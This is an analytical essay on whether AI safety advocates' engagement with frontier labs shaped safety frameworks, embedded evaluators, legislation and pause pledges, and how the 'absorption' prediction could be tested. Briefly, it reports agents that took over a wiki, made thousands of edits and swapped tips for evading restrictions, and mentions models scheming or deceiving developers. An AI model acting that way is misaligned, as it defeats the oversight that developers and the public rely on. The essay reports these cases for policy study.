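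Hassabis argued that the government's recent emergency restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed the need for predictable procedures. In a related complaint, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked how the administration judged a model's risk to national security under a review system that was officially voluntary (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The government was already intervening without a law specifying when or how it should.

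A body that depends on the labs for money might hesitate to fail their models. It would be more independent if fees were compulsory and a government agency could overrule it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule FINRA.

Amodei wants the government to have more direct power. The mandatory testing and blocking power that Anthropic proposed in June would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, Quartz (2026) reported. In his November essay, Amodei lists five principles for legislation:

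1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Companies must submit to testing and auditing.
3. Labs must host embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.
5. The law must pace the frontier, so that safety work can keep up with capability.

The fourth principle is a counterexample to the idea that labs support only laws that match what they already do. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. A law would put the same limit on Anthropic's American rivals, so Anthropic can ask Congress for a longer waiting period than it adopts on its own.

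Amodei's position on state laws has also shifted. In June, he wanted federal law to override state rules on the specific safety functions it covered, but leave states free to regulate issues like child safety. By November, he wanted a federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz reported, with states free to go further in most areas, which would protect laws like SB 53.

### Whether the labs weakened the laws

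Lab practice made disclosure laws easier to pass. Legislators could copy a format that several companies already used, and those companies could hardly call it unworkable. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also showed that a frontier lab could accept regulation while most of the industry was trying to prevent it.

The labs' record is much worse on limits than on disclosure. Despite the industry's lobbying, the legislatures of California and New York each voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the governors stopped both bans from becoming law. The legislatures' votes make it hard to argue that disclosure was the most any legislature would accept. The governors' decisions don't prove that the labs changed either governor's mind, since investors and other technology companies lobbied too, and Governor Newsom of California gave his own reasons.

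Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. The main duties in these laws apply only to large companies, which weakens the simplest version of that charge, that big labs want rules their small competitors can't afford. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such revenue thresholds spare them compliance costs. A stronger objection is that the labs got laws they could comply with while continuing to race.

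In March 2026 Williams and Freund argued that if competition prevented Anthropic from pausing alone, the company should have been campaigning harder for strong regulation. Anthropic didn't propose binding tests until three months later, well after the fights over SB 1047 and RAISE. A ban on unreasonably dangerous releases didn't require legislators to know which danger would appear first, even if Amodei is right that stricter rules would have been premature in 2024.

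Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan to introduce many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Some already support a bill to ban superintelligence. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so the labs' support could matter most with Republicans. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed embedded evaluators, which many Republicans may accept. Winning Republican votes for the power to block a model, or for a 60-day wait, would probably take much more of the labs' money and political influence.

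## How much would have happened without the engagement

California's SB 53 makes large labs publish the kind of safety framework that the leading labs were already publishing. Reformers can take credit for that only if pressure from governments, customers or the labs' own lawyers wouldn't have led the labs to write frameworks anyway. We can't observe what would have happened without safety engagement, but some ways of estimating it are better than others.

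### Subtracting the world without engagement

The impact of engagement is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. Suppose a lab has a 0.9 probability of publishing a safety framework if safety advocates work with it and a 0.6 probability if they don't. Engagement then adds an average of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 frameworks per lab. If the advocates work with ten such labs, about nine will publish frameworks, but about six of those would have done so anyway, so counting all nine as successes of engagement would overstate its impact.

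A framework is useful only if it changes what a lab does. Suppose a lab with a framework has a 50% chance of adopting some expensive safeguard, and a lab without one has a 40% chance. Each extra framework produces 0.1 safeguards on average. Since engagement produces 0.3 extra frameworks per lab, it produces 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 safeguards per lab. The advocates who worked with ten labs saw nine frameworks adopted, but their work produced only 0.3 safeguards on average.

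That may be too harsh, because advocates can also improve frameworks that labs would have written anyway. If a framework written without their help raised the chance of the safeguard to only 45%, the overall chance would be 49% with engagement and 43% without it, doubling the advocates' contribution to 6 percentage points. They might also get a lab to act earlier, which is valuable if a dangerous model arrives in the meantime.

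Judging a cause's effect by imagining it absent gives odd results when either of two causes would have been enough. If a government summit and a rival's example would each have persuaded a lab to publish a framework, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit, even though removing both would change a lot.

Any estimate should therefore specify which engagement it removes. Removing one of Amodei's essays would change little, but removing all engagement since the mid-2010s would also remove Anthropic, METR and perhaps OpenAI. A reformer who credits engagement with METR's existence also has to hold engagement responsible for those labs.

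### Clues to what would have happened

Dates are the easiest evidence to check. A lab can't have copied a practice from a rival that adopted it later, but adopting it second doesn't prove copying, because both labs may have reacted to the same event. Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying, since two companies reacting separately would rarely choose the same unusual phrase.

CA23's essay attacks Anthropic's strategy at length, but it lists the company's probable effect on competitors' safety practices among the arguments in Anthropic's favor. This is more persuasive than the same claim from Amodei because CA23 has no reason to flatter Anthropic. However, CA23 doesn't necessarily know why Anthropic's rivals changed. A manager at a rival lab who admitted to copying Anthropic would be a better witness.

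Labs that had little to do with safety advocates can also serve as a comparison group, although they differ from the other labs in many ways.

### From METR's proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal for responsible scaling policies on September 26, 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. It thought it could realistically hope for more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

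Only those first three came before the promises companies made in Seoul, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates to May 21. Google DeepMind published its framework days earlier, and had probably known for some time what companies would be asked to promise. The other nine companies published theirs afterward. The summit is therefore an obvious rival explanation for most of the spread.

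The Seoul promise was far from enough on its own to get companies to publish a framework. Sixteen companies originally agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Three of the 20 already had one, and at most nine of the other 17 had published one by December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names IBM, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates among the original signatories, and none of these five is on METR's list.

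But engagement may also have shaped what the summit asked for. METR's proposal already cited a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary. In October 2023 her department issued a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called the list the most detailed official guidance available. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the government's support and said the company wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. The similar wording suggests British officials and the safety advocates had influenced each other.

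If that is right, Seoul shouldn't be treated as a separate cause, and engagement deserves some credit for what followed it. But engagement doesn't deserve all the credit, because Britain had its own reasons to hold summits and might have asked companies for some kind of safety promise anyway.

The White House commitments of July 2023 set no level of danger at which a company had to stop. At Seoul ten months later, companies promised to set such levels and not to exceed them. METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy came in between, so engagement probably made the Seoul promise more specific. Without it, the promise might have looked more like the White House commitments. But models were also improving quickly, which may have made governments more demanding.

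The frameworks' wording supports this too. Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (ARA)" among the dangers in its framework, which is METR's term and abbreviation for a model's ability to get resources, copy itself and adapt. Companies also seem to have borrowed from one another. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", and Microsoft rates danger as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's first framework did.

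METR's *Published company policies* also offers example drafts and help to labs that want to write a framework. This could spread good ideas quickly, but it also makes it easier for a company to publish a respectable framework without thinking much about what it would do in a crisis.

Cohere's framework gives some idea of what companies might have written without this influence. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, all of which would worry its customers and lawyers. Most of the other frameworks concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and several also cover AI that automates AI research, which safety advocates had been warning about for years. Cohere is an imperfect comparison, though, because it doesn't build the most capable models and has less need to plan for their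 dangers.

Engagement probably deserves most of the credit for the frameworks' basic design, in which a dangerous test result triggers a safeguard or a halt. It deserves much less credit for the number of companies that have a framework. Its contribution to the halt now counts for much less than it did. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks in December 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two months later.

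### Comparing the labs

The table uses six labs to illustrate how closely ties to the safety community correlate with better practice. The third column shows how many of METR's nine common elements each framework contained in December 2025, and the last column shows the Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2026.

| | Ties to safety advocates | First framework | Elements | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
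| **Anthropic** | Very close | September 2023 | 9 | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | Close, but weaker since 2024 | December 2023 | 9 | C |
| **Google DeepMind** | Close | May 2024 | 9 | C |
| **Meta** | Few | February 2025 | 9 | D+ |
| **xAI** | Some, mostly through Elon Musk | 2025 | 6 | F |
| **Z.ai (formerly Zhipu)** | Few | None by July 2026 | – | D- |

The three labs with the closest ties published their frameworks at least eight months before Meta did, and they have the best grades. The number of elements is less informative, because METR counted whether a framework covered each subject, not how strict it was. Meta therefore gets full marks despite its narrow definition of critical risk.

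These differences could make engagement look more effective than it was. Labs whose founders were already worried about catastrophe were more likely to welcome safety advocates, and they might have been more careful than other labs anyway. These labs also know what safety advocates want to read, which could raise their grades because several of the institute's reviewers share the advocates' concerns.

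The differences between labs could also understate the effect of engagement, because engagement reached the comparison group too. Meta, xAI and Zhipu all made the Seoul promise. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI when Musk founded it. If Meta wrote its framework because of a promise that safety advocates had helped to design, comparing Meta with Anthropic leaves out part of what engagement achieved.

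Chinese labs are an even weaker comparison. They work under different laws, have fewer chips and are further from the most dangerous capabilities, so there could be many reasons why one of them lacks a framework.

Following one lab as its ties changed may be more useful. OpenAI lost Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley from its board in 2023 and the leaders of its superalignment team in 2024. In 2025 it loosened its framework, as we would expect if those people had been preventing it from doing so. But it also turned on stronger biological protections that July and invited embedded evaluators in 2026. Either the remaining safety staff still had some influence or OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Anthropic loosened its own framework without losing its safety-minded leaders, so the departures may not have caused OpenAI to loosen its framework.

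### Embedded evaluators at two labs

Outside evaluators started working inside Anthropic by October 15, 2026, and OpenAI announced its own program 32 days later. This looks like a race to the top, and some of the evidence is unusually direct. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 12, the day Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, Altman called it great and said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also used Amodei's phrase, "employee-like access". He had little reason to praise a rival's idea unless he wanted to be seen adopting it.

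Altman added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. He had a reason to avoid appearing to follow Anthropic, but other evidence supports him. OpenAI had already brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo Research's pilot builds on earlier joint work, including tests of training meant to stop models from scheming. On September 29, Apollo Research wrote that it had been taking steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator for a couple of months, so those steps probably began before Amodei's essay appeared.

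Both labs were also under pressure from recent incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an incident OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips for evading restrictions. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that week, and American politicians were discussing urgent regulation. NPR also reports that Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face attack had drawn public attention to catastrophic risk.

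Six companies then promised in the White House accord to use outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited both the accord and its own earlier commitment when it announced METR's access. In its November announcement, OpenAI presented its program as a way to keep the accord's promises and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

An ordinary auditor who visited occasionally could have satisfied the accord, so it can't fully explain the labs' moves toward giving evaluators employee-like access. Google, Meta and SpaceX accepted the same terms but don't seem to have announced such access. The two labs whose leaders publicly promised it in September have gone furthest. This suggests that the exchange between Amodei and Altman had its own effect, although the companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors.

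Anthropic's example was probably the main reason for the wording of Altman's promise and part of the reason OpenAI acted as soon as it did. It mattered less to whether OpenAI started a program at all, since OpenAI was already giving evaluators more access and might well have started something similar within a year or so. OpenAI then provided less access than Altman had promised, so the example changed its behavior less than its public statements.

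Earlier engagement may have mattered more than Amodei's essay. The incidents gave labs a reason to invite outsiders, but METR and Apollo already had staff, methods and years of experience with frontier models. METR had argued in January 2025 that AI models could be dangerous before their public release. Without such groups, a worried lab might have relied on a consulting firm like Accenture, which Anthropic also uses and which would probably have known less about how a model might deceive its developers.

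### Other reasons for a lab to be careful

The threat of lawsuits gives labs a reason to prevent harms that a victim could trace to their products. It is a good explanation for filters against dangerous requests but a poor one for detailed public promises, which a victim's lawyers could quote in court.

Customers want reliable models that keep their data safe. Anthropic might have moved product engineers to security work after its agents misbehaved even if nobody there had worried about extinction. But few customers would ask a company to test whether its models could copy themselves.

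The timing of many changes is consistent with labs acting out of fear of regulation. Labs adopted frameworks while governments were considering strict rules and loosened them as Washington lost interest. They made new promises in September 2026, when the White House was considering a binding version, according to Open Magazine. Reformers could claim part of the credit because some of them had helped persuade governments to consider rules, but so could abolitionists, who had been lobbying the same governments.

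Public incidents best explain the training pauses of summer 2026, but they don't explain the biological protections that Anthropic and OpenAI turned on in 2025. At that point there had been no AI-assisted biological attack, and the Trump administration was hostile to regulation. The European Union was finishing its code of practice at the time, so regulation may still have played a part. Even so, these protections are some of the better evidence that frameworks changed what the labs did.

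### The same question about speed and safety

Anyone who says rival labs would have scaled up their models anyway should also ask whether those labs would have adopted safeguards anyway, but supporters of engagement and abolitionists each tend to ask only the question that helps their case.

Nate Soares, writing as So8res, says lab leaders make the excuse that they can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. In this argument, they take full credit for its safety but no responsibility for its speed. Amodei is more careful, because he admits that being ahead accelerates the field. He argues that one company's good practices change what its rivals do, but he doesn't estimate how much competition from that company also changes their speed, or which practices they would have adopted without Anthropic.

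Abolitionists often make the opposite mistake. They may say that labs adopt only cheap safeguards, which they would have adopted anyway, but that the AI boom would have come years later without early money and research from people worried about AI. Remmelt Ellen estimates that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, which assumes that other companies would have been slow to pursue something very profitable. If they had been that slow to build chatbots, they might have been even slower to adopt safeguards that earned them nothing.

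Mikhail Samin argues that Anthropic's reputation draws extra people into building frontier AI. But some of the company's safety researchers may also be unwilling to work at other labs, and an abolitionist who blames Anthropic for the extra builders should also credit it for the extra safety researchers.

These assumptions can decide the whole argument. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab's safeguards prevent 10 units of harm and its contribution to speed causes 10 units. The result then depends entirely on how much of each its rivals would have supplied without it:

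| | Credit for safeguards | Blame for speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals would have supplied half of both** | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| **Rivals would have supplied 90% of the speed and 10% of the safeguards** | +9 | −1 | +8 |
| **Rivals would have supplied 10% of the speed and 90% of the safeguards** | +1 | −9 | −8 |

The percentages for speed and safeguards can differ, but both need evidence. Reformers can reasonably argue that rivals were more likely to supply speed than safeguards because the market rewards speed more. That has been true since ChatGPT's release, but it was less true in 2020, when Google and Meta were reluctant to pay for very large models. Abolitionists can reasonably argue that governments would have demanded safeguards once powerful models appeared. That is plausible for basic testing, but less so for pause thresholds, which safety advocates did much to invent.

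The right percentages have also changed over time. Early backers and researchers probably affected the speed of AI progress a lot, because few others were willing to pay for it. Someone who joins a large lab today probably affects that speed much less, because the lab has plenty of money and other applicants. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who joins today can take credit only for work that the next applicant wouldn't have done.

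## Whether the absorption prediction can be tested

The absorption prediction should be easier to test than counterfactual impact, because people can observe what labs do with their promises but not what would have happened without safety engagement. A fair test requires a forecast written down beforehand and agreement on what result would prove it wrong. Abolitionists have partly met the first condition, but neither they nor the reformers have done much to meet the second.

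### What people forecast in 2023

Critics objected to RSPs within weeks of Anthropic's first one. On October 25, simeon_c (2023) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the design of RSPs allowed "overselling while underdelivering", and expected the framework to be "negative by default". This forecast has a known date, but whether RSPs do more harm than good is nearly as hard to check as their counterfactual impact.

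Six days later, Nate Soares reviewed the companies' policies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now" and gave every company an F. Even the most conscientious labs planned to keep scaling by default and gave only vague conditions for stopping, which he called "a clear recipe for disaster". But he thought it was good that companies had started to name such conditions. His objection was that the promises were too weak, so it would still apply if Anthropic had kept all of them.

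Habryka came closer to the absorption prediction. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, he complained that Anthropic's policy didn't "really have any teeth". He also doubted that anyone could design a safety benchmark that would withstand "billions to trillions of dollars of economic pressure". But he roughly shared Greenblatt's 60% forecast that Anthropic would fill in its missing standards, so he wasn't confidently predicting absorption.

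By his own account, Habryka was much more definite in person. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the company couldn't meet its requirement to secure its models against state-backed hackers, and that everyone should assume it would change the requirement before having to meet it. Anthropic changed it in February 2026. This is an impressive prediction if he remembers it correctly, and he named Greenblatt as someone who could confirm how often he had complained. But he published this account only after the change. He also expected the change because he thought the requirement was unachievable, whereas the absorption prediction covers reforms that a lab could carry out but finds too expensive.

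Other skeptics expected Anthropic to keep its promises in name only. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Soares's review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, argued that Anthropic could satisfy its promise to define ASL-4 with a loosely worded blog post. Another predicted an argument over whether Anthropic had defined it correctly. Neither seems to have expected Anthropic to withdraw the promise, as it did in March 2025.

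A later reviewer of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, writing before OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025, said more bluntly that the policy didn't strictly require a pause. The reviewer also didn't expect Anthropic to keep a pause in place until its safeguards were sufficient.

Reformers made forecasts too. On October 24, 2023, Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's increased the probability of a pause if a lab couldn't put protections in place quickly enough. He gave no figure, and an increase from 2% to 10%, for example, would still leave a pause unlikely, so the lack of a pause under Anthropic's policy doesn't refute him.

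### Yudkowsky's claim to have been right

After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the RSP. He asked readers to stop being surprised each time his cynicism proved justified. He also told them to "tally only how things *end up*" when scoring him, and not to call him wrong whenever a company made a new promise or gave some arguable sign of hope.

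A LessWrong commenter asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. The commenter had searched the web with an AI research tool, which turned up MIRI's criticisms of safety tests, and had found a passage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about why no company wants to miss out on the money from AI. The commenter replied that a policy can be insufficient without being empty, and that not every prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma betrays the other.

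Another participant remembered a long conversation at LessOnline, a 2024 conference, in which Yudkowsky made several predictions of this kind to Anthropic staff, with 30 or more people in the room. The first commenter accepted that the people who were there should give him credit. Others don't know his exact words, how confident he was, or what else he predicted that day.

The commenter was right to ask. Yudkowsky probably expected Anthropic to abandon the policy, since that follows from almost everything he has written about AI companies. But a forecaster will seem more accurate than he is if his followers remember only his correct predictions. The commenter gave more credit to Mikhail Samin, who publicly called Anthropic untrustworthy in November 2025, three months before the change.

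### A market with rules

The best test anyone set up in advance was a prediction market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Habryka created the market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...*, after arguing with Hubinger about whether the RSP would ever force a pause. Users bet on whether the commitments would make Anthropic stop scaling for a month or more.

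Habryka and Hubinger were to decide together how the market resolved. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in a fixed order, including Soares, Karnofsky and Christiano. A trader asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped its commitments. Habryka answered that the market would resolve to "no" unless clearly stronger commitments replaced them, so nobody could later count a weaker policy as a success.

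Traders on Manifold put the chance of a pause at 35% in the autumn of 2023. Their estimate later fell to 21%, then 11%, and was close to zero by April 2026. Only a few dozen people were betting, and they used play money, so these figures are at best a rough guide to informed opinion. But they show that a pause seemed possible to people who followed the subject closely.

The market had one serious flaw as a test of absorption: a "no" could mean two opposite things. Anthropic might have avoided a pause by getting its security ready in time, as reformers hoped, or by weakening the requirement. In May 2025 it did some of both, excluding more insiders from the standard and then, days later, putting new security measures in place. It would have been better to ask separately whether Anthropic met the original requirement.

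One trader also worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on, which would count as a "yes". The trader put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem at about 5%. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 lasted more than a month and was partly about security, but it shouldn't count as a "yes" because Anthropic had already dropped the relevant commitments.

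### How both sides can avoid being wrong

If a lab promises an expensive safeguard and then drops it, an abolitionist can say the prediction came true. If the lab keeps it, the abolitionist can say the safeguard must have been cheap, or the lab wouldn't have kept it. Someone who reasons this way will never find evidence against the prediction and can't use it to forecast anything.

Abolitionists could instead say beforehand how much a reform would burden a lab, then accept the result. But most arguments about the burden start after the lab has acted. For example, a critic who now says Anthropic's biological safeguards were a small burden on the company should be able to name a measure that would have been a large one.

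Yudkowsky's scoring rule is right to deny companies credit for a promise until they have given something up to keep it, but he didn't say when a promise has "ended up" kept. A broken promise counts for the prediction immediately, while a promise kept for five years never counts against it, because the lab might still break it in the sixth. Every promise needs a date after which it counts as kept if the lab hasn't broken it.

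Mowshowitz has come closer to saying what would change his mind. In April 2026 he wrote that he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period and the pause was "importantly costly". He deserves credit for volunteering this, but he didn't say how long or how costly the pause would have to be.

Reformers make the same mistake when they describe every retreat as learning. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 revision was "about learning from design flaws and making improvements". He wanted people to judge each change on its merits instead of assuming that a weaker commitment was a bad sign. This is reasonable for any one change, but if reformers always treat a stricter policy as evidence of commitment and a looser one as evidence of learning, no revision could show that a lab had given in to commercial pressure.

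Reformers could avoid this by judging the overall direction of a lab's revisions, since a company whose revisions only reflect what it has learned would tighten some expensive requirements too. Karnofsky also says he has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. Publishing it would let others check whether those circumstances had arisen.

METR's early warning that voluntary commitments would be insufficient causes a similar problem. The warning was honest and turned out to be correct, but it lets reformers claim credit when a voluntary policy works and say they expected the failure when it doesn't.

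### Two explanations for a broken promise

If labs break promises that hurt their business, that may not support the absorption theory, because a plain collective action problem predicts the same thing. Under absorption, commercial pressure changes what a lab wants, so it would resist restraint that hurt its business even if its rivals had to accept the same. Under the collective action explanation, the lab would still welcome restraint that applied to everyone. Someone who accepts that explanation therefore has good reason to work for a law, which someone who accepts absorption would expect the labs to undermine too.

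Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should move someone between these explanations. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone starts out thinking that each is 50% likely, and that a lab would drop a pause pledge with a probability of 0.9 under absorption and 0.8 under a collective action problem. After the lab drops its pledge, the probability of absorption is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53%

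The broken pledge has moved this person by only three percentage points. Next, the lab delays a training run although no rival has done so. How much this matters depends on whether the delay was costly:

| | Probability under absorption | Probability under a collective action problem | Chance of absorption afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The lab drops its pause pledge** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| **It then delays training, and the delay is costly** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 31% |
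| **It then delays training, and the delay is cheap** | 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |

The chance of absorption falls to 31% if the delay was costly, but returns to almost exactly 50%, where it started, if the delay cost little. Two people could therefore agree on every event and every number in the table but still disagree about absorption because they disagree about how costly one delay was.

Each additional broken pledge would be only weak evidence for absorption. Ten would raise its probability from 50% to about 76% if they were independent, but they aren't, because labs copy one another's policies and react to the same rivals.

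Anthropic's retreat is still good evidence against the optimistic view, which some people held, that safety frameworks would bind the labs without any law. If those people would have given a dropped pledge a probability of only 0.3, then seeing one should raise the chance of absorption relative to their view from 50% to 75%. METR and Karnofsky say they never shared that optimism.

### Whether six weeks was costly

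Anthropic's delay illustrates how hard it is to judge afterward how much a lab gave up for safety. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety projects. Those are the employees a company would least want to move if it cared only about staying ahead.

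On the other hand, Anthropic could easily afford the delay. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It kept selling its existing models, and if the AI Futures Project is right, the delay set its research back by only a few days.

The delay was therefore a fairly large sacrifice if measured by time lost on the next product, but a small one if measured by research progress or money in the bank. The absorption prediction doesn't specify which measure to use. Amodei also has a reason to exaggerate the sacrifice, and abolitionists have a reason to play it down. The right value seems to lie between the two rows in the table. Someone who weighted the rows equally would use a probability of 0.325 under absorption and end up at about 42%.

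### Chemical plants and hens

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 for a dropped pledge were invented. A better estimate would start from how often companies in other industries keep voluntary promises.

The American chemical industry adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to sign up to codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. But in the early years it did not require outside inspections or punish members that ignored the codes.

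In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the plants of companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies, using emissions data that plants had to report to the government. They found no evidence that joining made companies reduce pollution faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. They concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation without doing what it requires.

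Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates this. They found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar plants, but that the program greatly reduced accidents. A company gains a lot from preventing accidents, which can shut down a plant and injure its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The program seems to have worked best where it asked companies to do what was already in their interest, as the absorption prediction would suggest.

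Responsible Care is a good comparison for the White House and Seoul commitments, which groups of companies made with no penalties for breaking them. It is a weaker comparison for Anthropic's RSP, which was one company's own policy and mattered to many of its staff. Outsiders can watch the few frontier labs more closely than they could watch thousands of chemical plants, but they could measure each plant's emissions far better than anyone can measure catastrophic risk from a model.

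Pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens turned out much better. Animal welfare groups persuaded hundreds of food companies to make them, often by threatening individual companies with public campaigns. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of such groups, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. The coalition has an interest in showing that its campaigns work, but McDonald's, for one, reached its American target about two years early.

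Cage-free eggs cost more to produce, so the pledges are evidence against the idea that companies drop every reform that costs them money. But some of the largest buyers did worse. Kroger replaced its goal of being entirely cage-free by 2025 with one of about 70% by 2030. Walmart made its 2025 pledge conditional on supply, price and customer demand, an escape clause much like the labs', and fell well behind. Several states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so the pledges weren't the only cause of the shift to cage-free eggs.

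The egg pledges are a useful guide to reforms like filters and embedded evaluators, which cost money but let a lab keep competing. They suggest that companies often keep such promises when the target is clear and someone is ready to embarrass them for missing it. They are a much weaker guide to a pause, because a grocer that buys more expensive eggs can still sell eggs, while a lab that pauses stops making its next product as its rivals carry on. The 89% figure would be far too optimistic for a promise to pause.

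Two industries are too few to establish a base rate, especially since both are well known because researchers or campaigners found them interesting. To estimate one properly, researchers would need to compile a large list of voluntary corporate promises, have someone rate how burdensome each was without knowing the outcome, and count how many the companies kept.

### Four tests to agree on now

Abolitionists and reformers could still agree on tests for the next two years. They would need to name judges in advance, as Habryka did, and settle what restraint counts as a sacrifice. They could count restraint that holds back the training or release of a lab's most capable model for at least 30 days, while a rival has a model about as good, and when no law or recent incident forced the lab to act. Anthropic's November delay would probably qualify. But nobody had agreed to this rule when Anthropic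 announced the delay, so it would be fairer to apply the rule only to future cases.

These four tests would be a reasonable start:

| | Deadline | Evidence against absorption | Evidence for absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's January training run** | March 31, 2027 | METR confirms that Anthropic met a standard it wrote down before starting, or Anthropic waits at least 30 more days because it hasn't | Anthropic starts without meeting the standard, or lowers it first |
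| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | December 31, 2027 | Anthropic observes it for every new frontier model, including at least one when a rival is ahead | Anthropic skips, shortens or ends it, and no law replaces it |
| **An outside evaluator's advice against a release** | December 31, 2027 | The lab holds the model back for at least 30 days, or until the evaluator is satisfied | The lab releases the model sooner without satisfying the evaluator |
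| **A binding federal law** | December 31, 2028 | At least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a named bill that lets the government block training and requires a 60-day wait | At least two of them oppose such a bill or lobby to remove either power |

Any other result would count for neither side.

The first two tests depend on pledges that Anthropic has already made. The company says it wants better security and alignment before it starts the run, but a test needs a specific written standard. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the other pledge, a wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait is easier to check because METR's staff already work inside the company. Anthropic gives up little by waiting while it is ahead, so the test requires at least one wait when it isn't.

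The third test might never produce a result, because evaluators rarely advise publicly against a release. There may be more opportunities to run it if outside reviews become routine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. An evaluator who advised against a release in confidence would need permission to reveal it, so labs would have to agree in advance to let evaluators publish at least a yes or no.

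The fourth test would be the most informative because it would separate the two explanations for a broken promise. If the labs break promises only because their rivals won't hold back, they should want a law that makes those rivals hold back too. If commercial pressure has changed what the labs want, they should praise the idea but work to weaken the bill. Amodei has already proposed both of the powers named in the test.

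Suppose the labs would have a 20% chance of passing this test under absorption and a 60% chance under a collective action problem. A pass would then lower the probability of absorption from 50% to 25%, a much bigger change than the three points from a dropped pause pledge. The result would be less clear if the labs opposed a bill because it didn't bind Chinese developers, since they could still be facing a collective action problem with China. The judges should therefore also check whether the labs support a version that takes effect only after an agreement with China.

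## Whether a campaign to halt development would have done better

Even if frontier labs failed every test of the absorption prediction, that would not show that abolitionists had a better plan. Reform may have achieved little, but a campaign to halt AI development might have achieved even less with the same people, money and time. It would have met many of the same obstacles. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that banned only the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so he would have been very unlikely to sign one that stopped labs from training new models.

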